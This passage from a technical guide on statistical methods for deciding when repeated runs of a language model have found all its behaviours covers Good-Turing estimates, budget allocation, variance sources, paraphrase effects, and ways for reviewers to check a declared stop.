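The evaluator doesn't know in advance which prompts vary, but can run a pilot to find out. Five runs of every prompt would use half the budget and almost certainly identify all ten variable prompts. Using the other half on those ten would reduce their unseen share to about 6%. The pilot works because these prompts vary so much. If the model refused a prompt 99% of the time, there would be a 95% chance that all five runs were refusals and the prompt looked constant.

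Noorani and colleagues derive a general rule for dividing a budget. They want to collect answers to many questions so that the correct answer is rarely missing from the sample. In their theory, they assume that the model gives each answer with exactly the probability that it is correct. The chance that t queries to a question miss the correct answer is then the average unseen share:

θ(t) = Σ p(1 − p)ᵗ

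where the sum covers all possible answers to that question. One more query reduces this by

θ(t) − θ(t + 1) = Σ p²(1 − p)ᵗ

Each query to a question reduces its unseen share by less than the query before. By their theorem, the best division of queries uses one threshold for all questions. The evaluator queries each question until the next query would reduce its unseen share by less than the threshold, and chooses the threshold so that the average number of queries fits the budget.

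The proof moves queries between questions without changing their total number. If the last query to question A reduced A's unseen share by less than one more query to question B would reduce B's, then moving that query from A to B lowers the average unseen share, so the original division wasn't the best. Once all the questions have reached the same threshold, no such move lowers the average.

The rule minimises the average unseen share but does not necessarily make every share small. The next table applies a threshold of 0.1 percentage points to four kinds of prompt, assuming the evaluator knows the probabilities.

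| Prompt | Queries before stopping | Average unseen share at the stop |
|---|---|---|
| One behaviour | 1 | 0% |
| Refusal 99%, compliance 1% | 2 | 1% |
| 20 equally likely behaviours | 77 | 2% |
| 1,000 equally likely behaviours | 1 | 99.9% |

The rule stops querying the last prompt at once, because no single query can reduce its unseen share by more than 0.1 points. That makes sense when the evaluator can use the queries better elsewhere, but it leaves the list of behaviours for that prompt almost empty. The second prompt is more worrying for a safety evaluation. The rule stops after two queries, which have a 98% chance of missing compliance, while it allocates 77 queries to a prompt whose 20 behaviours may all be harmless.

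In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the reduction from the data. Noorani and colleagues use N₂, the number of answers that have appeared exactly twice. An answer with probability p appears exactly twice in t + 2 queries with probability

[(t + 2)(t + 1)/2] × p²(1 − p)ᵗ

Summing this over all answers gives the average value of N₂. Without the factor in brackets, this sum is the reduction, so for large t the reduction is approximately 2N₂/t². If three answers have appeared twice in 20 queries, one more query should reduce the unseen share by about 6/400, or 1.5 percentage points.

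The estimate is zero whenever no answer has appeared exactly twice, as after the first query, three identical answers or ten different ones. A rule that stops at the first low estimate would therefore never make a second query, so it needs a minimum number of queries. Noorani and colleagues also seem to have reversed an inequality in their printed algorithm. They write the change as a negative number, −2N₂/t², and stop when it is at or below a threshold. Taken literally, this stops the search while another query is still worthwhile, which is the opposite of what their theorem requires.

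The experiments tested the method using Llama-3 8B on 250 questions about geometric shapes and 250 about dates, and Mixtral-8x7B on 300 school maths problems. Half of each question set was used to calibrate the method and half to test it, with results averaged over 50 random splits. For each question, the method produces a set of possible answers. If the correct answer may be missing, it adds the label "everything else", which makes the set correct but uninformative. The table shows how often each of the three methods needed this label when they used similar numbers of queries. The target is the share of sets that should contain the correct answer, counting the label as correct.

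| Questions | Target | CLM | SCOPE-Gen | Noorani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes | 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
| School maths | 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
| Dates | 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |

Noorani and colleagues adapted two earlier methods, CLM and SCOPE-Gen, by adding the label. The new method does better partly because it divides the queries better and partly because it uses the Good–Turing estimate to build better sets. In separate tests, dividing the queries better helped most when the budget was small. The advantage can disappear at higher targets. For geometric shapes with a 90% target, the new method needed the label for 76% of questions and CLM needed it for 77%.

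The results also depend on how the method groups answers. Noorani and colleagues count two answers as the same if one entails the other and the second does not contradict the first. Under this rule, "Queens, New York" and "New York City" would count as the same birthplace.

The theorem and the estimator assume that queries to the same question are independent. If repeated seeds make a server return ten different answers twice each, N₂ is 10 and the estimated reduction is 5 points, so the rule may continue to make queries that only return copies. The guarantee that the sets will reach the target is more robust because it requires only that the calibration and test questions are exchangeable. But it applies to the average over all questions, so sets for easy questions can be correct more often than the target and sets for hard ones less often.

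If the evaluator can name a behaviour in advance, a rule that draws more samples for prompts where it is rare may be more suitable. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* describes such a rule for correct answers to maths problems. The rule draws at least 16,384 samples per problem, then continues until there are 10 correct answers or 32,768 samples in total. Sampling usually stops at the minimum for problems with a success rate well above 0.06%. If 32,768 samples contain no correct answers, the problem's success rate is below about 0.009% with 95% confidence.

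### How much variation comes from prompts

Several recent studies measure how much of the variation in results comes from differences between prompts and how much from sampling. They use the law of total variance, which for a result that is either 0 or 1 gives

total variance = variance of pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term comes from prompts having different rates, and the second from runs of the same prompt giving different results. For the behaviour that occurs half the time on 10% of prompts, the terms are nearly equal, at 0.0225 and 0.025.

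Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran most of their AI agents 64 times on each question. On GAIA, a set of tasks that require reasoning and tools, differences between questions accounted for 30% to 77% of the variance, depending on the model and the difficulty. On FRAMES, which requires finding and combining information from several documents, they accounted for 50% to 71%. The 30% figure came from GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA tasks, where it was right only 6.6% of the time.

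They use these two parts of the variance to decide how to spend a budget. With n questions and T runs of each, the variance of the average score is

(variance between questions)/n + (variance within questions)/(nT)

If the total number of runs, nT, is fixed, only the first term can change, so the evaluator should use as many questions as possible and rerun them only when no more are available. In their example, 100 questions with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 questions with 40 runs each. This assumes that questions account for 83% of the variance, a larger share than they found in any of their tests. At 30%, the lowest share they measured, the reduction is still 61%.

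However, their formula for confidence intervals divides the whole variance by nT, as if every run had used a new question. If questions account for half the variance, and 100 questions are run 4 times each, the formula gives a standard error about 37% too small for a claim about all similar questions.

Wang found that sampling usually contributed more variance than the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error from choosing questions was typically less than half of that from sampling, so the choice of questions accounted for less than a fifth of the total variance. These figures are for the difference between two models on the same questions, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the variance came from sampling at a temperature of 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, while the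 total hardly changed.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested different ways to spend a budget on 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan, based on a pilot, that added questions first and then new wordings. In a reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents on 89 computer tasks, the published intervals, which reflected only variation between reruns of the same tasks, separated 4 of 16 pairs of models with neighbouring scores. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software around the model, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

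Reruns that add little to an estimate of an average can still be essential for finding rare behaviours. A behaviour that occurs 1% of the time on a prompt has a variance of only 0.0099, compared with 0.25 for one that occurs half the time. In Messing's safety data, the variance between repeated gradings of whether replies crossed safety lines was about 30 times as high for prompts about sex crimes as for requests for specialised advice.

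*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to grade language learners' replies, explains how to plan such studies with *generalizability theory*. The evaluator runs a pilot to estimate how much variance comes from each source, then uses these estimates to predict the precision of other designs. The method treats runs as *nested* within prompts, meaning it assumes that the third run of one prompt has no special connection to the third run of another. Using the same seeds for every prompt may create such a connection.

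### Rewording the same request

A paraphrase is also a new prompt and may produce behaviours that the original doesn't. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models ten versions of a request for uses of a plastic bottle and ran each version 100 times per model.

| Source of variance | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
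|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 41% | 51% |
| Version of the prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Different effects of a prompt on different models | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated runs | 11% | 34% |

Excluding differences between models, the prompt accounts for about 82% of the remaining variance in originality but only 31% in the number of ideas. How best to balance reruns against new wordings therefore depends on which differences the evaluator cares about. These figures include more than the effect of paraphrasing, because only four of the prompt versions made minor changes, such as rewording or adding typos. Others changed the approach, for example by asking the model to take on a creative persona.

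In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) focused on changes that keep a question's meaning. They added typing errors, spaces and quotation marks to questions from standard tests, or had GPT-4o paraphrase them. These changes accounted for about half the variance in correctness for most open-weight models, and for more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The researchers ran each version only once, so these shares also include sampling noise and are upper limits on the effect of wording. Running each version several times would separate the effect of wording from the noise.

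Paraphrasing usually had much less effect on accuracy than typing errors and similar changes to words. The next table shows the largest drop within each type of change, averaged over six tests.

| Model | Changes to words | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 points | 5.7 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 points | 0.9 points |

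Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have made the questions easier by standardising the language, so paraphrases written by people might have a larger effect. Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, if as many become right as become wrong. An evaluator who wants a list of behaviours would therefore have to compare individual answers rather than average accuracy.

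A paraphrase must also keep the instructions that affect the output. In Messing's MMLU test, four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the length limit cut off many of its replies. Messing excluded it because counting those replies as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%.

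## Checking a stop after it has been declared

An evaluator who declares a list of behaviours stable is predicting that further runs would not change it. A reviewer with access to the model can test this prediction by doing some of those runs. If the provider has withdrawn the model, the reviewer can still check the saved outputs and the code for the stopping rule.

### Holding back some of the runs

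An evaluator can check a stop without new runs by holding out some of the existing ones. Calatayud, Bernardo-Madrid and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the solution landscape enables more reliable network community detection*, set aside 100 partitions at random and sort the rest into clusters of similar partitions. They calculate a *validation score*, the share of the 100 that fit into an existing cluster. They repeat this with 100 different random selections and suggest stopping when the score exceeds a chosen level, such as 0.9.

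Two partitions are similar if the distance between them is below a threshold. The distance is the average fraction of nodes that their best-matching communities don't share. This similarity isn't transitive, so the clusters could depend on the order of the runs. Calatayud and colleagues avoid this by sorting the partitions from best to worst before clustering them. An evaluator could similarly sort runs by a grader's harm scores.

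They tested the method on a network that links 4,999 species of land mammal to the regions where they live. They ran two algorithms 1,500 times each: Infomap, and a Bayesian blockmodel that can find a wider range of patterns.

| Algorithm | Distance threshold | Runs for a score of about 0.9 or more | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infomap | 0.025 | Just over 900 | 188 |
| Infomap | 0.2 | 200 or fewer | 2, from all 1,500 runs |
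| Blockmodel | 0.2 | Far more than 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Blockmodel | 0.55 | 1,500 | Not given |

The threshold determines which partitions count as the same, and it affects the answer as much as sameness rules do for language models. At a threshold of 0.2, two maps of the world's wildlife regions can differ over about a fifth of the Earth's surface and still count as the same. The two Infomap clusters held 970 and 530 partitions, and their best members differed on whether most of Africa belongs in one region with Eurasia.

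The blockmodel scored 0 at a threshold of 0.2 because no two of its 1,500 partitions were within 0.2 of each other. If its results fall into fixed groups, the birthday argument used earlier for Louvain suggests that there are at least 375,000 groups. Raising the threshold to 0.55 increased the score to about 0.9, but Calatayud and colleagues reject that threshold as too loose because matching communities could then share less than half of their nodes.

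A process that never repeats itself scores 0, so it correctly fails. Louvain produced 29 different partitions in 29 runs and would also score 0, even though those runs met the 2025 rule's criterion for having stabilised.

A score of 0.9 is a modest standard, because about one run in ten still shows something new. If 10 runs in a fresh batch of 100 showed new behaviour, the 95% upper limit on the share of runs that would do so would be about 16%. Repeating the selection of held-out runs 100 times makes the score depend less on any one selection, but it doesn't add any runs.

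The score is also closely related to the Good–Turing estimate. If behaviours have fixed definitions, holding out one run at a time is the leave-one-out procedure behind that estimate. A larger held-out set makes the check slightly stricter, because it catches some behaviours seen two or three times as well as those seen only once. But a behaviour that appears in none of the runs can't lower the score, and copies from reused seeds raise it because each copy has a match.

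Blanco, Lazagabaster and colleagues used a similar check in their study of fossil herbivores, *Two major ecological shifts shaped 60 million years of ungulate faunal evolution* (2025). They ran Infomap 10,000 times, divided the resulting partitions into ten parts and held out each part in turn. A held-out partition passed if it was at least 75% similar to at least one partition in the other nine parts. Almost all passed, which they describe as a "nearly complete exploration of the solution space".

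That description fits the results Infomap usually gives, but not necessarily all those it can give. A partition with a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in any one run has a 90% chance of not appearing in 10,000 runs. Blanco and colleagues mainly needed to know whether the communities in their best partition were reliable, and the main ones reappeared in nearly all the other runs. An evaluator looking for a rare failure would need a stricter test.

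### Searching for what the reruns missed

Reruns are more likely to miss rare results, which a different kind of search may find. Morea tried one after the 2026 rule had stopped a series of Louvain runs. The method measures how often each pair of nodes ended up in the same community. It fixes the nodes that consistently stayed together, then tries every assignment of the remaining "fuzzy" nodes. It keeps only partitions with a higher *modularity* than the average rerun. Modularity measures how far the number of links inside communities exceeds the number expected by chance.

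Trying every partition of the whole network is possible only when the network is very small. *Partition Space Maps for Community Detection* (Morea, 2026) lists all 877 partitions of a seven-node network. A ten-node network has 115,975 partitions, and a 50-node network has about 2 × 10⁴⁷.

In all three kinds of network that Morea tested, the search found partitions that the reruns had missed. In a ring of five tightly linked groups with a few loosely attached nodes, Louvain had reached the highest modularity but had not found all the partitions with that score. A noisy ring of 50 groups had many high-scoring partitions that Louvain rarely returned. In a real network of research collaborations, the search also reached a higher modularity than the reruns had.

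Morea's figures plot each partition by its modularity and mark which method found it. They show that missed partitions exist and how good they are, but not how often Louvain would return them. Morea also doesn't give the number of runs or the tolerance used, so a reader can't work out what the stop was supposed to guarantee. The figures don't count everything the reruns missed, because the search discards partitions below the average and never moves the fixed nodes, which include any node that every rerun put in the same community.

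These results show that the reruns had not found everything, but the next run may still have been unlikely to show something new, which is all the stopping rule implies. If the search found 500 missed partitions, each with a probability of one in a million under Louvain, together they would add 0.05% to the unseen share, a hundredth of a 5% tolerance. Some missed partitions may even have a probability of zero, because Louvain's fixed procedure for improving partitions might never end at them. To test whether new partitions were in fact unlikely, Morea would have had to freeze the list and continue the reruns. If 30 of the next 300 had shown unlisted partitions, for example, the novelty rate would almost certainly have been above 5%.

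For a language model, a search can supply the missing probabilities. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so anyone with access to those can calculate how often the reply would occur without sampling it.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) uses beam search to measure how often models reproduce text from their training data. *Beam search* extends several partial replies at once and keeps only the most probable ones (20 in this test) after each token. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the chance of a near-copy was about 1%, estimated from 10,000 ordinary samples. Beam search found replies that made up 89% of that probability, using about as much computation as 20 samples. Twenty ordinary samples have an 82% chance of missing a behaviour this common, and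 they did miss it in this test.

The method suits memorised text because a few wordings hold most of the probability. It would probably do worse for a behaviour that the model can express in thousands of ways, because each wording might be too rare to stay among the top 20 even if the behaviour as a whole was common.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) goes further by putting an upper limit on the probability of everything the search has not reached. Its program repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished reply and gets the model's probability for every possible next token. A fixed check classifies each completed reply as acceptable or not. The upper limit is the total probability of the replies that are still unfinished.

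An evaluator could adapt this to a list of behaviours. If the graded replies cover 97% of the probability and all show listed behaviours, the unseen share is at most 3%. Unlike the limits from sampling, this one is certain if the grader always gives the same verdict on the same text. On tests of privacy, code security and toxicity, Wadhwa and colleagues certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method did with the same budget.

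The evaluator needs the model's full token probabilities, which usually means having the weights. Long replies are also difficult to search. If the most likely token has a probability of 95% at each of 100 steps, the most likely reply has a probability of only 0.6%, and the search may have to examine an enormous number of other replies to cover most of the remaining probability.

### A stability test that every series passed

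Sometimes the fault is in the test. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) reports an audit of the author's own study. In that study, eight open models read each prompt two to five times and listed its parts, such as rules and conditions. One aim was to find how many runs it took for the number of parts to settle.

After each run, the test calculated the average number of parts so far. A series passed at the point from which this average stayed close to the average of the whole series. The two averages are equal after the last run, so every series, even one of random numbers, passes by then.

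The tolerance was ambiguous as well. The documentation described it as 5% of the final average, but the code used 0.05 parts. Here is a made-up series of four runs:

| Run | Parts listed | Average so far | Distance from the final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 12 | 10.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 9.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 11 | 10.00 | 0.00 |

The series settles at run 2 if the tolerance is 5%, which is 0.5 parts here. If the tolerance is 0.05 parts, it settles only at run 4, where it could not have failed to settle. Of the study's 98 combinations of model and prompt, 80 settled before their last run with the 5% tolerance and 50 with the 0.05-part tolerance. The data don't show which reading of the tolerance is right, and Sarkar concludes that the study can't support a recommendation for any fixed number of runs.

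A corrected test would still be of little use for checking a list of behaviours, because two outputs can each list ten parts but share few of them. In 92 of the 127 combinations in the study's main comparison, the runs did not all list the same parts.

An evaluator can catch such faults before collecting data by testing the stopping rule on made-up results. The rule should never stop if every run shows a new behaviour, and if every run shows the same behaviour, it should stop at a run that the evaluator can calculate in advance. The first check would have exposed the flaw in the 2025 rule for community detection, and the second the error in the 2024 formula.

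The audit also found that the study's software cut off any reply that took longer than 60 seconds and recorded a connection failure. An earlier version of the study had concluded that models from two developers were inaccessible. Sarkar withdrew that conclusion because the time limit had most likely caused the failures, although the models were no longer available for testing to confirm this.

Discarding failed runs can seriously weaken a stopping rule, because it may remove any behaviour that comes with long reasoning. Suppose 12 of 300 runs time out and the other 288 show nothing new. Ignoring the timeouts gives an upper limit of about 1% on the share of runs that would show a new behaviour. The limit rises to about 6% if all 12 might have shown one.

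Sarkar collected the data between 30 May and 11 June 2026. On 17 August, Sarkar found that the provider had withdrawn four of the eight models on 15 July, so nobody can do fresh runs for half of the study. The audit was possible only because Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, and it found every fault without new runs of the original evaluation. A reviewer may have only a few weeks to test a stop on a hosted model.

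### A fresh batch

The most direct check is to apply the frozen-list test described earlier, with new seeds and at different times from the original runs. The reviewer counts how many of the new runs show a behaviour that isn't on the list. The reviewer adds nothing to the list during the batch, so a new behaviour that appears in three runs counts three times.

Suppose the claim is that the unseen share is below 1%. The reviewer does 299 fresh runs.

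| Runs with an unlisted behaviour | 95% upper limit on the unseen share | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | Supports it |
| 1 | 1.6% | Leaves it open |
| 3 | 2.6% | Leaves it open |
| 7 | 4.4% | Refutes it |

If the unseen share were exactly 1%, an average of about three of the 299 runs would show something new, and the chance of seven or more doing so would be only 3%. One new behaviour is therefore compatible with the claim, though it proves that the list was incomplete. If that behaviour is dangerous, the evaluator should investigate it regardless of the tolerance.

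A reviewer who may want a second batch should plan for it at the start. Giving each batch a permitted error of 2.5% keeps the total at 5% and raises the size of each from 299 runs to 368. If the first batch fails, the reviewer adds the new behaviours to the list, freezes the list again and runs the second batch.

The fresh runs are useful even if they show no new behaviours, because the reviewer can compare how often the known behaviours occur in each set. If the model refused in 70% of 300 original runs but in only 58% of 299 fresh ones, a difference that large would have about a 0.2% chance of occurring if both sets were independent runs from the same distribution. The model or the server has probably changed, or the runs within each set weren't independent. In either case, the original stop is weak evidence of how the model behaves now.

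The batch should match the conditions the claim covers. In the telecom tests by Vatsa and Eiers, Qwen3.8-27B worked on its own on 114 tasks and never reached a state missing from the training data. When the same model attempted the same tasks with a checklist and its thinking mode on, 24 of the 114 conversations reached an unseen state. A reviewer who tested only the first setup would have passed a list that lacked states reached in the second.

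### Comparing the real order with shuffled ones

A *discovery curve* plots the number of distinct behaviours against the number of runs. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) points out that published catalogues of language model errors give only the final number of error types, so readers can't see whether discoveries had slowed down. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives more detail. For 20 maths problems that models attempted repeatedly, it reports the number of distinct solution strategies in each run, the total across runs and how many each further run added.

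The shape of a single curve depends partly on chance. Vatsa and Eiers put their 1,721 training conversations into 200 random orders and measured the gap in each, meaning the number of conversations after the last new state. The median gap was 176, close to the 179 in the real order, but 95% of the gaps fell between 18 and 677. The exact form of the rule of three would turn those two gaps into limits of about 15% and 0.4%, from the same conversations. An evaluator therefore can't shuffle the data several times and report the longest gap.

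Averaging the curve over all possible orders removes this luck, but it also removes any information about timing. The average curve depends only on how often each behaviour appeared, and its last step equals the Good–Turing estimate, f₁/n. To detect a change during the runs, the reviewer has to compare the actual order with the shuffled ones.

For example, suppose a behaviour appears five times in 300 runs, always after run 200. If the order doesn't matter, the chance of this is

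(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (300 × 299 × 298 × 297 × 296) ≈ 0.4%

The provider may have changed something around run 200, so the evaluator should restart the count from there. If the list has 20 behaviours, though, a pattern that suggests such a change is much less surprising in at least one of them, so the reviewer should allow for the number of behaviours checked.

### Planting a behaviour

A reviewer can also test whether the evaluation would detect a new behaviour. Before grading, software has a 1% chance of replacing each output with a prewritten example of a behaviour that isn't on the list. A set of 1,000 runs will contain between 4 and 17 of these examples about 98% of the time. If none is recorded as new, the grading or record-keeping is probably faulty.

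The examples should vary in wording and difficulty, and the grader shouldn't know which outputs are examples. If the grader recognises all 59 of 59 examples, its miss rate for examples of that kind is below 5% with 95% confidence. It may still miss a behaviour that looks more like one already on the list than the examples did.

Planting can also reveal reused seeds if the software uses each run's seed to decide whether to replace its output. At a planting rate of 1%, about 10 of 1,000 runs with different seeds will contain the planted behaviour. If the runs cycle through the same five seeds, there is a 95% chance that none will contain it; otherwise, at least a fifth will.

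The planted outputs test only what happens after the model has replied, so they can't show whether the original runs covered enough server conditions. The reviewer must remove the planted outputs before counting K or estimating frequencies.

### What to report

*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) includes a useful example of how to report runs. Its table has one row for each combination of model, task and prompt version, with the number of runs, questions, attempts and failures, the collection dates and the reason for any exclusion. The study accounts for all 4,396 attempts: 3,997 in the main analysis, 34 in groups that were too small and 365 with other versions of the prompt. It set the minimum group size before anyone examined the results.

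For a stopping claim, a reviewer needs the following:

- the exact claim, with its tolerance and confidence level
- the prompt, model version, sampling settings and seeds, and the time of every run
- the sameness rule and the version of the grader, with the date when the evaluator fixed them
- the stopping rule, including the units of every tolerance and how often the evaluator checked it
- the number of runs planned, completed, failed and excluded, and how the evaluator combined separate batches
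- how often each behaviour appeared, and the run in which it first appeared
- every raw output
- the results of all fresh batches, including any that failed

The list should include how batches are combined, because this can change the result. Sarkar measured some prompts more than once and tried two reasonable rules for choosing which measurements to use. The runs agreed perfectly for 27.6% of model-prompt combinations under one rule and 20.5% under the other.

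With these details, an evaluator can make a claim that others can test: "We froze a list of four behaviours on 2 November. Between 3 and 9 November, we did 299 runs of the same model version at independent random times, each with a new seed and at temperature 1. All 299 completed and none showed a behaviour outside the list, so the unseen share for this prompt that week was below 1%, with 95% confidence."
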